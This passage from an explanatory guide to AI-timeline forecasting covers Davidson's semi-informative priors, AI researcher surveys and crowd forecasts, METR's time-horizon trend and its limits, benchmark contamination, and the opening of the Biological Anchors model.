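Under this formula, 70 years of failure lower the estimate only a little if the first-trial chance was already low. With a first-trial chance of 1/300, the chance of AGI within ten years would have been 3.2% if research had only just begun, and the failures reduce it to 2.6%. Anyone who arrives at 1% must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take many centuries. The failures lower the estimate more when the first-trial chance is high. However high that chance is, the formula can't give more than 10/80, or 12.5%, for the next ten years. A forecaster who says 50% is therefore relying on evidence that the method leaves out, or counting trials differently.

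Two other choices affect the result, though usually less. The first is the number of imaginary successes, which the formula sets at one. A smaller number makes each failure count for more. With half a success, 100 failures reduce a chance of 1/100 to 1/300 instead of 1/200. Davidson considers any number from a half to one reasonable. The second is when to start counting failures. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, raises the 2.6% to 3.0%.

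A forecaster can choose b by judging the chance of success within the first 100 years of effort, which people can form a view about. A 25% chance over that period is equivalent to a first-trial chance of 1/300. This helps with the objection of a commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch's guide to the method, who called the approach useless because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial". Nobody in 1957 did have a real chance of building AGI, but the forecaster doesn't have to judge that year on its own. Davidson also tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. These make early success much less likely, but after about fifty years their yearly chances of success are within a factor of two of the simple rule's, provided the forecaster makes no assumption about how many steps remain.

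### Counting effort instead of years

The AI field does far more research each year now than it did in 1960, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the total required.

Counting this way raises the probability only if AI research grows faster than research usually does. Davidson used 4.3% a year as the normal growth rate and 11% as the rate for AI, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half normal years. The 70 years of failure count as about 174, and the next ten years as about 25. With b still at 299, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 25/(299 + 174 + 25), or 5%, almost double the earlier figure.

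His third kind of trial was a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. On his assumptions, that amount had increased tenfold almost eighteen times between 1956 and 2020. He expected three to six more tenfold increases by 2036, depending on whether the most expensive training run cost $100 million or $100 billion. Companies spent more than $100 million on a training run well before 2026.

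These were his estimates in March 2021 of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The combined central estimate gives each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Davidson set these weights by intuition. The combined estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. He also calculated that the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025, which is what happened under his definition.

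### How quickly evidence should take over

A prior like this is a good check on quick dismissals, such as the argument that AGI must be far off because decades of work haven't produced it. It also gives a forecaster a number to adjust. But it leaves out what people have learned about how AI works and what it can do. Davidson thought in 2021 that this omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI was clearly not close to AGI. Given what AI agents can do in late 2026, it probably now makes them too low.

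The next table shows how three of the ten-year priors respond to evidence of different strengths.

| Prior | Evidence 10 times likelier if AGI is near | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9% | 9% | 48% | 90% |
| 2.6% | 21% | 73% | 96% |
| 5.6% | 37% | 86% | 98% |

The three forecasters' probabilities still differ widely in relative terms after weak evidence, but nearly agree after very strong evidence. Some evidence is so direct that a prior isn't worth working out. Davidson's example is predicting the next iPhone's release date once Apple has announced it.

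Evidence about AI is rarely that direct, and forecasters have to judge how strong it is. Suppose a forecaster thinks that agents as good as today's would exist by now in 80% of the futures in which AGI arrives by 2036, and in 10% of those in which it doesn't. The agents are then eight times as likely to exist if AGI is near, and a prior of 2.6% rises to 18%. The forecaster might then consider AI's recent mathematical proofs. The same improvements in AI probably produced both the agents and the proofs, so the proofs are less surprising to someone who already knows about the agents, whether or not AGI is near. If they are only twice as likely when AGI is near, the probability rises to 30%. Treating them as separate evidence, as strong as the agents, would multiply the odds by eight again and give 63%.

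## Reading expert surveys and crowd forecasts

Most people don't know enough to judge the strength of evidence about AI, so many rely on forecasts from people who do. Such a forecast is usually an average of many answers, and it can shift by decades depending on whom the organisers ask, how they word the question and how they combine the replies.

### The surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted averages come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Grace ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the project's *FAQ* on the method. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the team contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 survey, for which the team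 widened the list to five conferences and a journal. They received 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the study in October 2025, two years after the survey.

The dates below are the years by which the combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
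| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Most respondents saw only some of the questions. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence, which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so a reader who thinks a war or a long ban on AI research is likely should expect a later date than theirs.

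Each person gave three points, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The team fitted a cumulative gamma distribution, a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100%, to each person's points. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year. The 2047 in the table is the year when the average curve crossed 50%.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that such machines will never exist. It also extends forecasts past the dates that respondents considered. In 2023, the median forecast for full automation was 93 years away, but respondents who had to supply probabilities usually considered dates no more than 50 years ahead, so their contribution to that median comes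 from the shape of the curve.

Averaging forecasts can make the median date jump even when few people have changed their minds. Suppose half of the respondents are sure that the machines will arrive within ten years, and the other half are sure that they will take more than sixty. The average curve then stays at 50% from year ten to year sixty. Adding one person to the first group would put the median inside ten years, and adding one to the second would put it beyond sixty. Real answers are more spread out than this.

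### A shift of 13 years and a gap of 69

The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by one year in the previous six years. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, and respondents may well have learned something from them. The conferences added in 2023 don't seem to explain the change, since including them had no notable effect on opinion.

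The answers about narrower tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of them in both years, such as folding laundry, and on average the expected date came only one year earlier. For 11 tasks it came later. If researchers had concluded that AI was simply progressing faster, these dates should have moved more. Researchers probably have firmer views about when machines will be able to fold laundry than about when they will be able to do everything, so news can more easily change the forecast for everything.

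The gap between the last two columns of the table is harder to justify. A job is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents in all three surveys put it more than sixty years later.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to deployment, which they say full automation requires. But the definitions of both milestones included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have pictured adoption anyway, which Grace and colleagues list among several possible explanations without settling on one. People might also think of a job, but not a task, as involving physical work. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Before the question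 about all jobs, respondents also had to say when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may well have made them more cautious.

Whatever the cause, anyone who quotes only 2047 has picked the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), Grace said her headline figure for the previous round "biasedly" left out the answers about labour. Adamczewski instead combines the two sets of answers. The discrepancy is much smaller at the early end, where the aggregate forecasts gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for jobs. The surveys are therefore more useful to a government planning for the next decade than to someone who wants to know the most likely century.

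### Asking for a date or for a probability

Grace's team also varied the question format. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied a date for each. The others received three dates and supplied a probability for each. Someone with a settled view would give answers that fit the same curve in either format.

The group asked for dates gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while the group asked for probabilities put the same chance at 34 years. The team had seen the same pattern in the earlier surveys. They didn't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and the published date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

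It isn't clear why this happens. One possibility is that someone asked for the year by which an event has a 50% chance assumes it will happen and considers only when. Someone asked for the chance that it happens within 20 years may first consider whether it will happen at all, and so give a low number. Forecasters can test themselves for this by naming the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not and then, a few days later, estimating the chance of AGI by that year. If the second answer is 30%, it contradicts the first, and they don't yet have a consistent forecast.

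### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title reflects the general direction of the results.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the median survey respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Respondents in 2023 had put a similar milestone 27 years away, around 2050. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, came in November 2026, less than two years after the later survey.

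The respondents answered in December 2024, before the agents and proofs of 2026, but the results were published in September 2026. A reader who goes by the publication date could easily mistake the answers for a reaction to those developments.

### Panels, tournaments and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute runs more frequent surveys. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, it surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month and compares their answers with those of the general public. It also surveys superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. The term "superforecaster" comes from a four-year contest that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers, picked the top 2% and put them in teams. According to *Asking Better Questions*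 (2023), these teams beat even the intelligence agencies' own analysts.

The institute can check many LEAP forecasts within a few years, which it can't do with a forecast for 2116. But frequent surveys take up the panellists' time. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, describes his own forecasts as "formal (if rushed)".

Even a careful panel's forecasts can be hard to summarise. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. A commenter objected that this misreported the answers to the question. Readers would do well to find the original wording before repeating such a figure, because several quite different things can look like a probability of progress. For instance, LEAP's date for AGI depends on the panel's agreement, so a panellist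 could be sure that AGI will arrive in 2035 and still answer 2040 because they expect colleagues to need five years to admit it.

Before LEAP, the institute held a persuasion tournament in 2022 on threats to humanity, including AI. Superforecasters and subject specialists made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Forecasts about 2100 couldn't be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers also scored people on how well they predicted other participants' answers, which they called intersubjective accuracy. This gives people a reason to take the question seriously, but they can all score well even if they all make the same mistake.

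Public platforms let almost anyone take part. On Metaculus, volunteers compete mainly for points and a public track record, and they can change a forecast whenever there is news. On Manifold, they trade with play money. Other markets use real money, which gives traders a stronger reason to correct a bad price, though that reason is weaker for distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 in twenty years if AGI has arrived by then, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Even if the trader were certain AGI would arrive in time, the contract would be worth only about 46 cents to them today, so reading that price as a 46% chance would greatly understate their confidence.

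### What averaging can fix

Large surveys look reassuring because individual mistakes tend to cancel in the average, but they cancel only to the extent that people make them independently. If one forecast is twenty years too early and another is twenty years too late, their average is right.

Let *s* be the size of a typical person's error, *n* the number of people, and *r* the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The typical error of the average is then

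*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Suppose each person's forecast is typically off by 20 years. If their errors are unrelated, the average of 100 forecasts is typically off by 2 years, and the average of 2,500 by 0.4 years. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.25, the average of 100 forecasts is typically off by 10.1 years, and adding another 2,400 reduces that only to 10.0.

AI researchers can easily make the same errors in their forecasts because they read the same papers, use the same systems and are surprised by the same developments. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal. But these methods are only partly independent. Forecasters on Metaculus in 2023 had also seen ChatGPT, and they could look up the latest survey before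 answering.

Grace and colleagues explain that the error band around the 2023 curve is narrower than the 2022 band because more people replied. The respondents didn't agree with each other any more closely. The band shows only how precisely the survey estimates researchers' average opinion, so a narrow band isn't evidence that the opinion is close to the truth.

### Who replies

Of the people contacted for Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), 85% didn't answer, so those who did may be unrepresentative. One commenter suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI had never opened the survey, and would have answered differently. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had a similar problem. Of its 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the most cited authors in AI. The conference attendees were also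 the most likely to reply, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

Grace and colleagues reply that 15% is normal for a survey of this size, and that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations tend to get about 10%. That is a fair defence of their effort, but a normal response rate can still leave a biased sample. Suppose the respondents' average chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 is 50%, and the people who didn't reply would have averaged 40%. The average for everyone invited would then be 41.5%. Without any assumption about the 85% who didn't reply, it could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

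The change in forecasts from one survey to the next is probably more reliable than the forecasts in any one survey. If the same sort of person tends to reply each time, the bias is similar in both rounds and mostly cancels when they are compared. It would not cancel if ChatGPT had changed which sorts of researchers wanted to reply.

Surveys that invite people through their publications can also miss those whose employers keep their best work secret. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. The company researchers may know more because they have seen systems that outsiders haven't. They may also have chosen their jobs because they already expected a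 great deal from AI, and many of them have a financial stake in its success. The interviews can't separate these explanations, but they show that a survey's result depends on how many people it reaches from each group.

### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

Expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting when it will advance, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. They know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, and they count the effects of question wording as evidence against the accuracy of the answers. They still think researchers' familiarity with the technology makes their guesses useful.

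Superforecasters, by contrast, have strong records on other subjects but often little background in AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues for trusting them over specialists on the risk of a biological catastrophe. The median superforecaster's estimate of that risk fell at about the 15th to 20th percentile of specialists' estimates. In support, the paper notes that people with lower estimates had been better at predicting other participants' answers, and that superforecasters had done better than academics at judging the likely range of effects of aid projects. The paper calls this evidence scant, and success in forecasting aid projects a few years ahead is a weak guide to accuracy about catastrophes over a century.

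By Todd's count, superforecasters have recently forecast AI less accurately than AI experts have. But they don't always predict slower progress. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Forecasting skill doesn't make up for a lack of AI expertise, or the reverse, and a reader who has both groups' forecasts should look first at where they differ.

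### When talking doesn't help

Missing information does not seem to explain disagreements like these, so talking may not resolve them. Superforecasters and specialists remained far apart after months of discussion in the persuasion tournament. Sarma and colleagues describe the same kind of disagreement among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians were decades apart even though they used the same definition.

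A wide spread of forecasts is itself informative, so ignoring them all, as some people do, goes too far. A planner can infer from the spread that people who know the available evidence well can still disagree about what it implies, and that anyone offering a precise date is relying on something the others don't accept. The spread does make the average harder to use. If one camp gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and the other gives it 4%, the average is 32%, which nobody in either camp believes. That may still be a sensible figure for a planner who has no reason to prefer either camp.

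Readers can make better use of the disagreement by looking for a question that will be settled sooner and on which the camps also differ. LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks is one example, since the three groups' medians are up to nine years apart and the earliest is two years away.

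## Extending a trend into the future

A forecaster can also answer LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks by extending the trend in past results, since several years of measurements exist. The best-known trend comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR tracks the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

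### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

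The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate where there was no usable time. Each AI attempted each task about eight times, and the team scored each attempt as a success or a failure.

AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer. The team fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each AI's results:

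P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is 5 hours and β is 1, the AI should succeed at 50% of five-hour tasks, 20% of twenty-hour tasks and 80% of 75-minute tasks. A technical note from METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon for any β as *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

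The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which assumes a constant doubling time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an AI works, according to the questions and answers in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Among tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

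The people METR timed were also new to each project. On a small set of problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If those ratios are typical, a "two-hour task" might take an experienced employee 7 to 24 minutes.

### How firm are the numbers?

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of those. The new set changed the recent trend:

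| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (reusing old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes for one version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed. With the newer set, a forecaster can defend any doubling time from three to nearly seven months, depending on the start date of the fit.

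The doubling time is still more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different treatments of the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. This makes sense because an error that scales every task's time by the same factor shifts all the horizons but leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis couldn't check.

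Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared that with how long it takes people. Difficulty barely rises with length for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the line to tasks that take weeks or months assumes that difficulty keeps rising with length at about the same rate.

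### From five hours to a working month

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the 228 tasks, rounded here to 5 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 33.4 times as long, so reaching it takes log₂(33.4) ≈ 5.1 doublings. That would take 35 months, until October 2028, if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 20 months, until July 2027, if it doubles every four.

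The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% range for the model ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a gap of 2.1 doublings, or about eight months at the faster pace and fifteen at the slower one.

The first results of 2026 were above the slower trend line. In January, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, had predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software were much too conservative, because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. But the 95% range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved so much of the task set that few tasks were left to show where its success rate fell to 50%.

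In May, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon passed 16 hours. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and METR stopped giving precise estimates above that level. The task set had become too easy to measure the best models.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon rose from 5 hours to 40, or three doublings, in about a year, roughly as the four-month line predicted. The seven-month line would have given only 16 hours.

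A working month is 2.1 doublings up from 40 hours, so at 3.6 months per doubling the horizon would reach it around the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate, made in 2025 from the long-run trend, was mid-2029, though they said the faster recent trend would put it in 2027. The comparison across 2026 is rougher than it looks because the 5-hour and 40-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

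### Which horizon would count as full automation?

Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to start being useful. They also cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most experts who have a month for a task would be better than people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries.

Someone could just as well choose a working year of 2,000 hours, which takes another 3.6 doublings. Those add 14 months at the four-month pace and 25 at the seven-month pace. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds two or more doublings. But perhaps few jobs contain a year-long task that can't be divided. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an AI with a fairly short horizon could do a lot of work.

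An AI that could do everything people can do might have a success rate above 50% on tasks of any length. Kwa and colleagues note that its time horizon could technically be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so a forecaster who uses one has to pick a finite horizon, as does anyone who builds a model that takes time horizons as an input.

The number would also have to differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to tasks such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends there, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An AI system with a time horizon of a working month in software could have a horizon of an hour in some other job.

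### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Growth that starts out exponential often runs into a limit. The usual model for this is again a logistic curve, now with the date on the horizontal axis. If *y* is the current level, *K* the ceiling and *r* the rate at which growth begins, the growth rate at any moment is

*r* × (1 − *y*/*K*)

If a logistic curve's ceiling is a hundred times today's level, growth runs at 99% of the exponential rate now and 98% after one doubling. No measurement of AI is precise enough to detect so small a slowdown. It becomes obvious only near the ceiling, and by the time the growth rate has fallen to half its original value, the curve is halfway to the ceiling.

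Growth can also be faster than exponential. In *hyperbolic* growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Chalmers's example is computers that design faster computers. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40 months.

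In the next table, all three curves start at 5 hours with a doubling time of about four months. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 500 hours.

| Horizon | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 hours (a week) | 11 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 167 hours (a month) | 17 months | 20 months | 23 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 24 months | 35 months | never |
| Infinite | 40 months | never | never |

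A horizon of about 40 hours after a year fits any of these columns. The curves reach a horizon of one working month within six months of each other, but their forecasts diverge widely after that.

METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data would greatly shift the estimated ceiling. That is a good reason to leave the ceiling out of the fit, but the lack of a slowdown is weak evidence that no ceiling exists. METR also found in March 2025 that an exponential fit the data much better than a hyperbola. Doubling times have since shortened, as they would on a hyperbola, but a one-time speedup, for example from a new training method, would look much the same over two or three years.

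### The world population of November 2026

World population offers a hyperbolic forecast whose date has just passed. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, fitted a curve to estimates of the population over roughly two thousand years:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *year*)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on the date in the title, making the predicted population infinite. The actual population that day was about 8.3 billion.

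The formula did well for a surprisingly long time. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion, and 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion. For 2020 it gives 27 billion, but there were fewer than 8 billion.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gave a reason to expect the world's population to grow faster and faster. People cooperate, so a larger population could get better at producing food and preventing deaths, and would then grow faster still. Around the time the paper was published in 1960, this pattern began to break down. As incomes rose and schooling and contraception spread, people chose to have fewer children, and the growth rate has fallen from about 2% a year in the late 1960s to less than 1%.

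The curve had to fail even without those changes. It implies a population of about 179 billion in November 2025, doubling in the next six months, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. A forecaster could have worked that out in 1960. The date at which a hyperbola becomes infinite is best read as a date by which something the formula leaves out must take over. For AI, those omitted factors may include the time it takes to build chips and power stations, run experiments and train a new model. How much they limit progress depends on how AI progress works, and a curve fitted to past horizons provides little information about that.

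### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on the idea that each advance in technology speeds up the next, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. His strongest evidence, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), is the amount of computing that $1,000 could buy over the twentieth century. It grew at least exponentially through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that when one slows down another takes over, so the overall trend continues.

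An exponential curve doesn't by itself give a date for the singularity. The "knee" where growth seems to take off moves with the scale of the chart. Kurzweil got 2045 by dating the singularity to the year in which people would create a billion times as much machine intelligence as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. A threshold of a million times would give an earlier date on the same curve.

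*The Singularity Is Near* also has a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gaps between events shrink towards the present. This is much weaker evidence, because people remember recent events in more detail and give them more weight. Someone might list two important events from the last ten years, two from the rest of the last century, two from the rest of the last thousand years, and so on. The gaps in that list would shrink steadily whatever really happened.

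Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected many of those milestones, became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argued that growth in nature follows S-curves and that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of one for an endless exponential. Modis fitted a logistic curve to the milestones and concluded that the rate of change was already near its peak.

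He was right that the data couldn't rule out a ceiling, but points from before a slowdown can't show where the ceiling is either, which counts against his own fit. AI's progress in 2025 and 2026 is also hard to reconcile with a general slowdown. Kurzweil's forecast depends on a new technology being ready each time an old one reaches its limits. That has happened several times in computing, which is decent evidence that it will happen again, though it doesn't show that the next technology will arrive on schedule.

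### When the score stops tracking ability

Curve-fitting also assumes that the numbers keep measuring the same thing. On an ordinary benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, that assumption fails as scores approach 100%. The curve then flattens even if AI is improving as fast as ever.

The way people build a benchmark can also distort its early scores. Kwa and colleagues point out that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, selected questions that the best models of the time got wrong, so scores started out artificially low. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. AI improved a great deal in between, but a line through those two points would overstate how fast it improved.

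*Contamination* occurs when test questions or their answers turn up in an AI's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, takes its problems from public software projects whose fixes are public too. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the description of a bug, without the code, and asked which file it was in. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time for projects in the benchmark, but at most 53% for projects outside it. The difference suggests they remembered some of the projects. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons calculated from SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on their own tasks, although they suspect errors in the benchmark's time estimates.

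The weak link between scores and paid work is a bigger problem for forecasts of transformative AI. AI is easiest to train and test on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so these tasks dominate both training and evaluation. METR's November update therefore added work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, newer models had moved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations.

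Tests on real assignments gave similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, whereas METR's tests gave about a week.

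Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses an 80% success rate, which makes the gap look even larger. He calculates that the METR trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Part of this gap probably comes from the comparison itself. Naam's 26.7 hours is converted from Epoch's index of many benchmarks, and METR didn't measure it directly. Some tasks that employees give an AI may also be impossible as described. If one in five were, even a perfect AI could complete at most 80% of them. But a great many tasks would have to be impossible to explain a difference between minutes and a whole day. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of job an AI can take over in an office.

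How much this delays a forecast depends on whether the gap is growing. If real work lags behind the tests by a constant factor of 33, which is Naam's lower figure for OpenAI, it is five doublings behind, or about 18 months at the current pace. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found some support for a constant gap. AI did worse on the "messier" tasks in their set than on tidy ones of the same length, but it improved at a similar rate on both. Naam thinks the gap is widening quickly, based on OpenAI's figures from June to October. If he is right, a forecast for real work needs a longer doubling time as well as a later start. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether he is right, but another year of figures collected in the same way probably would be.

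## Checking a model that produces a date

Extending a trend gives dates only for things that can be measured on the trend's scale. To put a date on fully automated AI research, forecasters build models that combine several trends with guesses about whatever nobody has measured. The arithmetic in these models is usually sound, so a reader should check the inputs. The reader can list them, mark which are measured and which are guesses, and then change them one at a time. This last step, called a *sensitivity analysis*, shows which input the date depends on most, and therefore which is most worth arguing about.

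### Biological Anchors

The best-known early model of this kind is the Biological Anchors report, which Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She first estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, by comparison with living things. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it performs about 10²⁴ while a person grows to the age of 32, which takes about a billion seconds. The nervous systems of all our ancestors performed far more over the course of evolution, perhaps 10⁴¹. Cotra weighted each of these comparisons and several in between.

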